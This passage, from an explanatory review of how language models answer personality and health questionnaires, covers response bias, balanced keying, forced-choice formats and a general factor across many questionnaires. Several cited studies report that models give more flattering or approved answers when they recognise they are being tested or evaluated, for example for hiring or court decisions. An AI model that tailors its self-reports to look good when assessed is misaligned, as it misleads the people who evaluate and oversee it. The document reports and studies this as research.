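| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.59 | −0.82 |

People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", but language models that agree more with the first also tend to agree more with the second. The formula gives a bias share of 81% to 90% in models and 9% to 16% in people. Five models each gave the same number for all 300 items, and leaving them out lowers the models' range only to 78% to 87%. The lowest bound of any confidence interval for the full panel is a correlation of 0.42, for agreeableness, which still implies a share of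 71%.

The same bias explains why the models' alphas fell so sharply on balanced scales. After recoding, it raises the correlation between items keyed in the same direction and lowers the correlation between items keyed in opposite directions, so the two effects nearly cancel when both kinds of pair are equally common. Across the 29 instruments, the models' average inter-item correlation fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95). In people this relationship was weaker (r = −0.41), and the average stayed well above zero on balanced instruments.

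More capable models tended to be less biased, but the bias did not disappear. Among the open-weight models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but a sample of 46 models is too small to rule out a moderate decline. The 95% interval around −0.25 runs from about −0.50 to 0.04. Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight ones. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion.

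Meyer and colleagues also varied the procedure by showing or hiding earlier items, reading the answer from the text or from the model's probabilities, and listing the response options in standard or reversed order. The link between keying and consistency held in all ten conditions, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95, and was about equally strong in models below and above 7.5 billion parameters. Reversing the options on every item made no difference, which is not surprising. If a model tends to choose the last option, the reversal changes a bias towards agreeing into one towards disagreeing, but all the raw answers are still biased in the same direction.

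Reverse-keyed items often contain a negation, which language models handle badly, so misread negations could have produced the pattern. Meyer and colleagues recalculated the personality correlations using only reverse-keyed items without a negation. The correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08.

### How the bias makes a general factor

A scale score is the average of the recoded answers. If a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, a fraction 1 − *p* of the answers carries the bias with a plus sign and a fraction *p* carries it with a minus sign:

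scale score = (1 − *p*)(trait + bias) + *p*(trait − bias) = trait + (1 − 2*p*) × bias

Directional response bias affects a scale's score fully when no items are reversed, half as much when a quarter are reversed, and not at all when half are reversed.

Now take two scales for unrelated traits and assume that each model has the same bias on both. Let *B* be the bias share, so that the trait has variance 1 − *B*, and leave out noise. If both scales have the same *p*, their correlation is

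(1 − 2*p*)² *B* / [(1 − *B*) + (1 − 2*p*)² *B*]

The formula gives the values below when *B* is 0.85, which is in the middle of the range that Meyer and colleagues found. The last column is the share of variance that the first principal component would explain if the models answered ten such scales, all measuring unrelated traits.

| Reverse-keyed share | Correlation between two unrelated traits | First component of ten scales |
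|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |

Even with a quarter of the items reversed, which many researchers would consider reasonable protection, one component accounts for 63% of the variance in scores on ten unrelated traits. The first component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires could partly reflect this bias. The distortion is much milder in people. With a bias share of 0.12, ten scales with no reversed items would correlate at only 0.12, and the first component would account for 21% of the variance.

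If a quarter of the items are reversed on one scale and three quarters on the other, the correlation between the scales is −0.59 instead of 0.59. A general factor that reflects only bias can therefore have positive loadings on some scales and negative loadings on others, just as a real contrast between traits would.

Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) warn in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* that people's response styles can inflate convergent validity when both measures use rating scales, and can make those scales worse at predicting anything measured another way.

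All of this assumes that a model's bias is the same on both scales. If the two biases are only partly correlated, the numerator of the formula shrinks in proportion to their correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the biases, two all-forward scales would correlate at 0.43 instead of 0.85, and two scales with a quarter of their items reversed would correlate at 0.29 instead of 0.59.

Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was stable in direction and size mostly within a single inventory and among instruments of the same type. It was less consistent between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. The false factor should therefore be strongest in a set of similar questionnaires, and weaker or split in two when a study mixes questionnaires with gambles.

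Other evidence suggests that a model's bias can vary with the prompt format and the set of questions. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) estimated how strongly 12 open-weight models favoured particular answers to factual and reasoning questions, and subtracted that preference. It counted a correction as transferable if it kept at least 80% of its benefit under new conditions. Corrections estimated with one prompt format transferred to another in about 10% of cases, and those estimated on one set of questions transferred to another in 22%. These questions have right answers, unlike personality items, but the result suggests that assuming a single fixed bias per model is too simple.

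### Why this is not ordinary agreement bias

The bias looked like acquiescence in the first studies. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and compared their answers with those of about a million people. Their index of agreement bias is the forward mean plus the reverse mean, minus 6, which is twice the bias estimate of Meyer and colleagues. The index was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, or 0.3 and 0.75 points per answer. The human average was near zero, and GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of people.

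All three models leaned towards agreeing. In the larger panel, some models agreed too much and others disagreed too much. Meyer and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that training for helpfulness taught the models to say yes, since such training should have made them all agree too much. They do not offer another explanation.

This argument rules out agreement bias as the source of the *variation*. All models could still share an equal tendency to agree, because that would leave the correlations unchanged.

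Studies that looked directly for acquiescence have not settled whether language models show it. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja and colleagues compared several survey biases in people and models and found no consistent human-like pattern. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun objects that their test of agreement used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", which make the meaning of "yes" ambiguous.

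Braun asked five models about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions were yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models answered "no" to the agree version 29% to 187% more often than they picked the equivalent option in the neutral version. Four of the five also seemed to answer "no" more often in the disagree version. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results had no clear pattern.

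The disagree version does not support that conclusion. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen "Void" or its equivalent, but a model that says "no, I don't disagree" is accepting that the clause is valid. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version, so if it followed the content, it should have answered "no" to the disagree question about as often. It answered "no" 1,476 times, which is less often than expected, not more often.

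The half-sum method avoids this problem. Across an agree question and a disagree question about the same text, a model that prefers neither word should say yes half the time on average, however it classifies the text. Braun's English counts give these percentages:

| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
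| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

On this measure, four of the models lean towards yes and GPT-4o barely leans. The apparent rise in "no" answers to the agree question may have come partly from the neutral question, which always listed the same option first. A preference for the first option would have inflated the baseline.

Some models, however, prefer "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tested whether models would recommend using a tool, and asked either whether using it would be wise or whether it would be unwise, a mistake or something to avoid. Some models mostly answered "no" to both kinds of question. They said "yes" 15% to 20% of the time to the first kind and, with one exception, 9% to 26% of the time to the second. These models look cautious if judged by the first wording, but judged by the others they recommend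 using the tool 75% to 90% of the time.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) provide the clearest evidence outside questionnaires that the bias runs in both directions. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, they gave 29 models logic questions about words such as "probably" and "might", and subtracted each model's accuracy when the right answer was "no" from its accuracy when it was "yes". Fifteen models leaned towards yes and fourteen towards no. The differences ranged from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen3 model to −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model. The direction varied even within the Qwen3 family, whose 4-billion-parameter model scored −0.57. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned moderately towards no (−0.25) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly towards yes (+0.10).

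### What balanced keying can and can't fix

The obvious remedy is to reverse-key half the items on every scale. Repeating the questionnaire is no substitute, because a stable bias produces the same answers each time. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a system called Scout gave the same answer to a repeated personality item about 93% of the time, compared with 73% for people, but it contradicted itself on opposing items about 21% of the time.

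Balanced keying cancels the bias in scale scores but not in individual items, so the bias still affects a factor analysis of the items. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* provides an example in people. The questionnaire has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, but the researchers still had to add an acquiescence factor to describe the items adequately.

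It also works only if the bias is equally strong on both kinds of item. Otherwise, half the difference between the two biases ends up in the trait score. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a study of human personality questionnaires, calls equal acquiescence on positively and negatively keyed items an improbable assumption. There is direct evidence against this assumption in language models.

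Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, asked models to answer a Lithuanian workplace survey as if they were particular employees, described by age, position and similar details. The study included 47 models that answer in text, among them the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The median model agreed with forward-keyed items 1.20 human standard deviations less than people did, and with reverse-keyed items 1.40 more. These opposite differences mostly cancel in an index that averages agreement over both kinds of item, on which the median model was only 0.21 standard deviations above the human average.

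A constant push towards one end of the scale can't produce opposite shifts, so Meyer and colleagues' equation would attribute nearly all of the difference to the trait, here a less favourable attitude to change at work. But the models also chose the middle of the scale on 38% of items, compared with 21% for people, and moving every answer towards the middle also produces opposite shifts. Balanced keying gives a model that favours the midpoint a moderate trait score, whether or not its trait is moderate. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation has no term for this preference.

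The formula can also count trait differences as bias when models misread the reversed items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested systems that return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, rated "I usually resist new ideas" 3.86 out of 5 on average, while people averaged 1.86. It treated most negated statements as if they were positive. If every model did this, the forward and reverse means would both rise with the trait, their correlation would be +1, and the formula would attribute 100% of the variation to bias even if the models differed only in the trait.

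The check on items without negations makes this an unlikely explanation for most of what Meyer and colleagues found, although a model can also misread a reversed item that has no "not" in it. Strong models can misread negations too. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78% of the time when a question contained "incorrect" or "invalid" and 21% when it contained "not correct" or "not valid". The wording may explain part of that gap, because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree.

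Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half the items of each instrument, which takes less work than rewriting the items. Nobody had tested this when they wrote. It would remove the effect of a preference for high numbers or for the last option, but not the effect of a preference for the word "agree".

No form of balanced keying removes social desirability bias. On a Neuroticism scale, the socially desirable answers are to disagree with items about worrying and agree with items about keeping one's cool. A bias towards these answers therefore moves the two kinds of item in opposite directions, exactly as low Neuroticism would.

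### How far the 81% to 90% reaches

The bias share is a ratio, so it can be high because biases vary a lot or because traits vary little. Suppose that biases have a standard deviation of 0.2 points in both people and models, while traits have a standard deviation of 0.6 in people and 0.1 in models. The bias share is then 10% in people and 80% in models, although models are no more biased than people. Something like this probably contributed to the result, since the estimated traits of the 56 models clustered near the midpoint, while people's were spread widely.

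In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Directional bias alone could produce correlations that high only if it accounted for at least 92% of the variation between models when all the items were keyed the same way, and more if some were reversed. Another shared factor is probably involved.

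Meyer and colleagues' panel also included many small models. Half of the panel had fewer than about 7.5 billion parameters, and different sizes of one model counted as separate respondents. The ten proprietary models most resemble the assistants people use, and their forward-reverse correlations were positive but weaker. Ten models are too few for a separate estimate, so the 81% to 90% figure should not be applied to leading models in particular.

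Using temperature zero is probably a minor problem. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as emotional tone and morality. Averaging several randomly sampled ratings, instead of using a single rating at temperature zero, raised the models' correlation with human ratings by only 0.03 on average.

Kriegmair and Wulff's main result is that models do differ in how they respond to content, which limits what the questionnaire findings imply. They divided the variance in ratings into what the models agreed on, each model's overall tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular response to each word, and noise. The particular responses accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for whether a word is pleasant to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. A model's deviations on one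 quality were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the others than from those of other models. However, an unusual rating of a word is very different from a trait such as caution, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict behaviour.

Studies without base models, which have had no instruction training, can't show whether that training created the bias. If it did, base models should show less of it, but the available comparisons suggest the opposite. Bhatt and Ivanova tested both versions of each model and usually found that answers were more evenly distributed after instruction training. On one set of reading questions with equal numbers of right answers for "yes" and "no", the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave one of the two answers about 91% of the time and the instruction-tuned version about 63%. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language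 Models* (2023) found that models tended to choose whichever option was labeled "A". When averaged over all orders of the options, the base models' answers to a US census survey were close to uniform, so most of their apparent preferences had come from the position of the options.

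## Social desirability: giving the approved answer

Socially desirable responding means choosing an answer because it makes a good impression. Unlike agreement bias, it depends on what the item says. On a Big Five questionnaire, giving the approved answers raises scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and lowers scores for neuroticism.

### Why balanced keying does not remove it

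Take a model whose true Neuroticism is 3, the middle of the scale, and give it one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item.

| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Neuroticism score | Estimated directional bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Agreement bias of one point | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Desirability bias of one point | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Recoding the second answer cancels agreement bias, but desirability bias still lowers the Neuroticism score by a full point, just as a real difference in the trait would. If *d* is the size of the desirability bias, the measured score is trait + *d* for every desirable trait and trait − *d* for Neuroticism, whatever the share of reverse-keyed items. If *d* varies as much across models as the traits do, two unrelated desirable traits will correlate at 0.50, and each will correlate with Neuroticism at −0.50.

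Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their half-sum and half-difference estimators count desirability as trait. Directional bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between their 56 models, so desirability and real traits together account for at most 10% to 19%. But directional bias cancels on a balanced scale, and desirability could make up much of the variation that remains. For their main personality results, they also presented each item in a new conversation, and models seem to give fewer approved answers when items are presented this way.

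### Scores shift when the test is recognisable

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) provided an early demonstration in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, each in a new chat session, and varied the batch size from 1 to 20 questions. If a model's answers depended only on the items, batch size should have made little difference.

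Asking GPT-4 20 questions per prompt instead of 1 raised its scores on the four desirable traits by about 0.75 points on the five-point scale, or 1.22 standard deviations of human scores. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, or 1.10 standard deviations. All eight models shifted in the desirable direction. When the number of questions rose from 1 to 10, the average shift ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4, with Llama 3 at 0.98. Within each developer's family, the larger or more recent model shifted more.

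Salecha and colleagues argue that the models infer that they are taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified five random items as coming from a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When the prompt contained a single question, telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey had about the same effect as presenting five questions together. This result supports the argument better than the effect of grouping questions does, because naming the survey barely changes the length of the prompt.

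The researchers then rewrote the items to check for agreement bias. With all items forward-keyed, GPT-4's shift was 1.15 human standard deviations, close to the 1.22 for the standard questionnaire. With all items reverse-keyed, it fell to 0.54. Agreement bias alone can't explain the remaining shift, because it would move all five scores in the same direction when every item has the same keying.

The drop from 1.22 to 0.54 doesn't isolate the effect of agreement bias. If desirability and agreement bias simply added up, the standard questionnaire, which mixes forward and reversed items, would shift by an amount between the all-forward and all-reversed versions. Instead, it shifted at least as much as the all-forward version. The reversed version relied on negations, so GPT-4 may have misread some items or found the approved answer harder to identify. Salecha and colleagues suggest that reversed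 items may also differ in meaning from the originals. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the randomness of the output made little difference.

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, used a similar design with questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. Four models answered as "a random member of the public", either one item at a time or with the whole questionnaire in view. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models gave significantly healthier answers when they could see the full questionnaire. In one of the other two, GPT-4o mini reported more drinking instead.

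But the single-item answers are not necessarily the unbiased ones. On the anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 21, the models averaged 13 to 16 when they saw one item at a time and 8 to 10 when they saw all of them. The general population averages about 3. All 14 shifts towards healthier answers brought the models closer to the published population averages. O'Malley notes that models may answer near the middle of the scale when they see items in isolation, and may also adopt a more clinical style when they see a full questionnaire. On the personality questionnaire, GPT-4's Neuroticism score moved away from the human average, so a shift towards realistic answers would not explain that result.

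Effect sizes also depend on which standard deviation is used. GPT-4o mini's anxiety score shifted by 8.6 standard deviations of its own repeated answers, but by 2.4 standard deviations of human scores. The first figure is so large mainly because the model gave nearly the same answers every time.

### The same personas, honest and flattering

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured how directly asking models to make a good impression changes their answers, and tested a questionnaire format meant to prevent that change. They generated 50 personas with known Big Five scores, drawn so that the traits correlated as they do in people. They then wrote a short description of each persona, using phrases such as "very" or "a bit" to convey the level of each trait. Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families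 answered as each persona.

Every persona answered under two instructions, one to be honest and the other "to give a really good impression of yourself". The models either rated 60 statements one at a time for accuracy or compared them in 30 pairs, always on a seven-point scale. Okada and colleagues estimated trait scores with item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate the probability of each answer to the respondent's trait score.

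For each language model and trait, the effect size *d_z* is based on each persona's good-impression score minus its honest score. It is the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation across personas. The sign is reversed for Neuroticism, so a positive value always means a shift in the desirable direction.

Suppose five personas shift by 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The average is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.32 and *d_z* is 2.5. If they shift by 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 instead, the average is still 0.8, but *d_z* falls to 1.3. A large *d_z* can therefore mean that the personas shifted a lot or that they all shifted by similar amounts.

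Testing nine models on five traits gave 45 effects for each format. On the rating scales, all 45 were positive, so every model shifted in the desirable direction on every trait. In the paired format, most models shifted much less, and many of the effects were close to zero. Okada and colleagues treat values up to 0.2 as negligible, and report that some models still shifted by more than that.

### Comparing statements that look equally good

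The paired format is a kind of forced choice, in which the respondent says which of two statements is more accurate instead of rating each one. In the graded version used here, the respondent also says by how much, on a scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) reports that research on people has found graded forced choice more reliable than the ordinary kind and about as valid.

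Forced choice does little to reduce socially desirable answering if one statement in a pair is clearly more flattering. Okada and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement would be in an adult, from 1 to 9. Each model rated every statement 30 times, and the statement's score was the average of all 60 ratings. They then used an optimisation program to choose 30 pairs, each combining two different traits, with each trait used 12 times and each combination of traits three times. The program first minimised the largest desirability gap within any pair, then reduced the remaining gaps. The largest gap was 0.18 points, and the average was 0.03.

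One pair consists of "Respect others", an agreeableness item, and "Remain calm under pressure", a reverse-keyed neuroticism item. Both scored 9.00. A persona one standard deviation below average on both traits is calm but disagreeable. The scoring model rates how well each statement fits the persona. If both items are equally good indicators of their traits, the fit is −1 for "Respect others" and +1 for "Remain calm under pressure", so the persona should favour the second statement by 2 units.

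If the instruction to impress adds 1.5 to both fits, both answers on rating scales become more favourable. The persona's estimated Agreeableness rises from −1 to 0.5, and its Neuroticism falls from −1 to −2.5. In the paired format, the fits become 0.5 and 2.5, but the difference is still 2, so the answer stays the same. With the pair "Respect others" and "Often feel blue", which scored 1.63, the instruction would have given the model an obvious statement to choose.

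However, the paired format recovered the personas' known traits somewhat less well. Okada and colleagues correlated the known scores with the scores estimated under the honest instruction. These correlations were usually lower for pairs than for ratings, although they stayed above 0.50 for most models. The difference may be partly because the paired format collected 30 answers and the rating format collected 60.

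Another possible reason is that the pairs mostly measure differences between traits. In all 30 pairs, both statements are on the desirable side of their traits or both are on the undesirable side, which is almost unavoidable when statements are matched for desirability. If we score Neuroticism in reverse, as calmness, each answer depends on the difference between two traits, and adding the same amount to all five traits leaves every difference unchanged. The pairs therefore show whether a persona is more agreeable than conscientious, but they provide very little information about whether it is high or low on all five traits. When statements differ in how strongly they reflect their traits, the answers carry some of this information, but not much if the strengths are similar.

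In the population from which Okada and colleagues drew these personas, the five traits correlate at 0.31 on average once Neuroticism is reversed, so a persona's average across the traits accounts for about 45% of the total variance. A measure that captured the differences between traits perfectly but not the average would correlate with the true scores at only about 0.74.

So matched pairs suppress a general factor whether it comes from flattering answers or from real differences in overall good character. If a general factor found with rating scales disappeared in matched pairs, we would not know which of the two had caused it.

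### Who decides what is desirable

The two models that rated the statements were also among the nine that answered the questionnaire. Okada and colleagues checked the models' ratings against human ratings of social desirability for 100 adjectives, drawn at random from a list of 500. Each model's average ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95. The two models also agreed almost perfectly with each other in rating the questionnaire statements, at 0.99.

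This is good evidence that the models' ratings track what people approve of, but weaker evidence that the pairs are closely matched for people. The check used single adjectives, not the statements. Even if model and human ratings of the statements also had a correlation of 0.95, a typical model rating would miss the human one by about 0.9 points on the nine-point scale, far more than the gaps of 0.03 that the optimisation achieved. However, the models' own desirability ratings may be the ones that matter for preventing flattering answers by language models.

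Desirability also depends on the situation. "Do things according to a plan" and "Have a vivid imagination" both scored 7.93 for desirability in an adult in general, but an applicant for a job as an auditor would easily see that the first is more desirable for that job.

The desirability ratings could also help separate approved answers from real trait differences, by comparing items within a trait. "Avoid contacts with others" and "Don't talk a lot" are both reverse-keyed extraversion items, but their desirability ratings are 2.17 and 4.98. A push towards approved answers should mainly affect the first, since the second is close to neutral, while a real difference in extraversion should affect both. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* (Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues, 2024) emphasises such item characteristics in a statistical model of faking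 by people, defined as deliberate distortion to appear overly favourable. Comparing items within a trait would keep the overall level, which matched pairs largely discard.

### What models do without being asked

The contrast between honest and good-impression answers shows that models can produce a flattering profile on request, which is not very surprising. *The use of GPT-4o and Other Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study by Phillips and Robie in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed business students at faking the personality of an ideal job applicant. We cannot infer from this how much a model makes its answers more flattering without being asked.

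The contrast can rank models in the wrong order by how much desirability distorts their answers. Suppose two models have a true agreeableness of 3.0. The first answers 3.0 when asked to be honest and 4.5 when asked to impress, a shift of 1.5. The second answers 4.4 and 4.5, a shift of 0.1. The second model looks almost immune to desirability, but its answer in the honest condition is already 1.4 too high. The personas' known profiles help to check the honest condition, but a correlation with those profiles would not reveal a constant upward bias. A model answering as itself has no known profile to check against.

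*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing unrequested behaviour by implying what would look good without asking for it. The study tested seven models on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, with about 1,000 scenarios per trait. In each scenario, the model chose among four actions, two typical of the trait and two not. In the neutral condition, the models were told that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In other conditions, they were told that their answers would inform a hiring decision or a court's assessment.

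When the job was at a psychological treatment centre, most models chose fewer manipulative and narcissistic actions than under the neutral instruction. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently across the conditions, partly because several models started near zero and could hardly go lower. A leadership job that involved harming employees usually raised Machiavellianism and narcissism scores, but the court scenarios had mixed effects. So the models' answers depended on who would read them and why, even without any explicit request.

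The researchers then explicitly told the models to project a ruthless profile for the leadership job. For most models, Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points, far more than when the prompt only described the job. Shifts produced by instructions can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of context alone. Because the models were told to look bad, this result doesn't measure how much an instruction to look good would exaggerate that effect.

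### Whether desirability separates one model from another

A shift towards approved answers can produce a general factor across models only if its size differs from model to model. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* includes the following average scores from a Big Five questionnaire, which three GPT models took 20 times each without any instruction to make a good impression:

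| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

The models' scores all differ from people's in the desirable direction, often by about one human standard deviation, except for extraversion in the two newer models. But the three models hardly differ from one another on openness, agreeableness or neuroticism. Where they differ, the pattern doesn't fit a desirability factor, because conscientiousness is highest in GPT-5 and extraversion is highest in GPT-3.5. Three models from one developer aren't enough to settle the question, but they show how a strong common tendency can coexist with little shared variation. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner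 and colleagues, 2024) similarly described the Big Five profiles of six older English-language models as "surprisingly homogeneous".

Salecha and colleagues' results give more reason to expect a social desirability factor. They compared eight models' trait scores when the models were given 1 question at a time and when they were given 10. The models' average shifts had a standard deviation of 0.32 human standard deviations. If true traits varied by the same amount across models, and each model shifted equally on all five traits, two unrelated desirable traits would correlate at 0.50 when the models were given 10 questions at a time. However, eight models is a small sample, and the researchers did not test whether models that shift more on one trait also shift more on the others. The models that shifted most were also among the more capable ones, so such a factor could be hard to distinguish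 from general capability.

A direct test needs many models answering many questionnaires. Plisiecki and colleagues have such data. In their table of 45 questionnaires, the first component has an absolute correlation of 0.91 with a questionnaire designed to detect socially desirable responding.

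## One dominant component across many questionnaires

The correlation of 0.91 may reflect a pull towards approved answers in most of the 45 questionnaires, but that depends on how Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) reduced each questionnaire to one number. They first released their study as *The Pinocchio Dimension*, after the puppet who wants to be a real boy, because they think the models differ mainly in experiential self-attribution, the tendency to describe oneself as having feelings, sensations, mental images and an inner voice.

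### From 1,411 items to one score per model

The researchers gave 1,411 questionnaire items to 50 models from 16 providers. The items cover personality, emotion, inner speech, psychiatric symptoms, well-being, and moral and political attitudes. The researchers sent each item in a separate request and recorded one answer at temperature 1.0, where answers can vary from run to run.

Each item came in three framings. The neutral prompt told the model only that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire and should answer with a whole number. The second told it to answer as a typical human would. The third asked about the model's "functional analog" of human states, meaning whatever in a language model comes closest to them. The main results use the neutral answers.

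Within each questionnaire, the researchers extracted the factor that accounted for most of the differences between models and gave every model a score on it. If a questionnaire had at least as many items as there were models, they used principal component analysis instead. They then ran a principal component analysis on the resulting 45 scores per model. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the second explained 12.0%. Ignoring signs, which are arbitrary here, 32 of the 45 scores correlated above 0.50 with the first component.

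### A first factor is not a trait score

A first-factor score weights the items by whatever separates these particular models most, unlike a conventional scale score. The first stage kept only this score from each questionnaire and discarded every other factor, even though one questionnaire measures the Big Five and another measures six traits. The 45 columns therefore do not correspond to 45 traits.

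This procedure favours a general factor. Suppose that each questionnaire measures five traits, and that 30% of the variance in every trait score comes from a factor common to all the questionnaires. The other 70% is specific to the trait, so any two trait scores correlate at 0.30. The first component of each questionnaire is the sum of its five trait scores. The common parts add up while the specific parts partly cancel, so the common factor's share of the variance rises to (25 × 0.30) / (25 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.70) = 0.68, which is also the correlation between first-component scores from any two questionnaires. Across 45 questionnaires, the first component of these scores would explain 69% of their variance, compared with 32% if each questionnaire had contributed one trait score instead.

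So we can't read 47.1% as the usual overlap between trait scales. In a follow-up, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, some of the same researchers (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) got a more direct figure by analysing the 1,308 distinct items in the original data without first compressing each questionnaire. The first component explained 19.2% of the variance, the second 8.4% and the third 5.1%.

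Noise in single answers lowers these figures. When the same models answered the same item twice, their two sets of answers correlated at only about 0.53, so roughly half of the variance in an item is repeatable. The first component accounts for about a third of this repeatable variance. That makes it a large shared dimension, but most of the repeatable variance lies outside it.

### Three tests of its meaning

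Plisiecki and colleagues first used the wording of each item to predict its loading on its questionnaire's first factor. Their method places items in a space of word meanings and finds the direction that best predicts the loadings. Words such as "panicking", "nauseous" and "dizziness" marked the high end, and "comply" and "permitted" the low end. But wording explained only 3.7% of the variation in loadings, and the sign of a loading is arbitrary in each questionnaire. A later version of the study avoids the sign problem by predicting each item's correlation with the overall component. One of its low-end clusters consists of hospitality words such as "restaurants" and "catering", so the word clusters are a weak guide to what the component means.

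The second test used the human-simulation framing, in which models answer as a typical human. For each item, the researchers divided the variance of the models' neutral answers by the variance of their answers under this framing. A high ratio means that the models disagree much less about the item when they all answer as a typical human. Many high-ratio items concern inner speech, imagery or empathy, though "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" also has a ratio of 15.7. The researchers then averaged each model's standardised neutral answers, giving more weight to items with higher ratios. This average correlated at 0.864 with the first component.

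The two scores come from the same answers, so some agreement was inevitable. A bigger problem is that every weight in the average is positive and the researchers did not recode reversed items, so a model that chose high numbers throughout would get a high score whatever the items were about. The 0.864 therefore shows that the component is close to a model's average answer on the items where models disagree, and a directional response bias would produce the same result.

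The researchers reply that models at the high end were further above average on high-ratio items than on low-ratio ones. This counts against a bias that is equally strong on every item, but it doesn't exclude a habit that determines the answer when an item, such as "How I dress is important to me", has no obvious answer for a language model.

In the third test, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated items on six properties. The researchers could match 289 of these items to the component. The table's first column of figures shows how each property, taken alone, relates to the strength and direction of an item's correlation with the component. The second column comes from a regression that includes all six properties.

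| Rated property of the item | Correlation | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Inner-life content | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| Observable behaviour | −0.227 | −0.093 |
| Beliefs about other people or the world | −0.052 | 0.036 |
| Dependence on a human body or social life | −0.031 | −0.011 |
| Pleasantness | −0.316 | 0.033 |
| Social desirability | −0.385 | −0.406 |

Only inner-life content and social desirability have coefficients clearly different from zero. Models at the high end tend to agree more with statements about inner experience and with statements that would make a person look bad. The second relation has the larger point estimate. Unpleasant content has no separate effect once desirability is in the regression. The six properties together explain 22.1% of the differences between items. The analysis was exploratory, and the raters hardly agreed on how much items depend on human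 life, so the regression can't properly control for that property.

This test doesn't settle the question of agreement bias either, because the regression's intercept would absorb any bias that raised all the items' correlations with the component equally. The ratings help explain why some items correlate more strongly with the component than others, but not why so many correlate with it at all.

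### Item signs and the missing control for agreement

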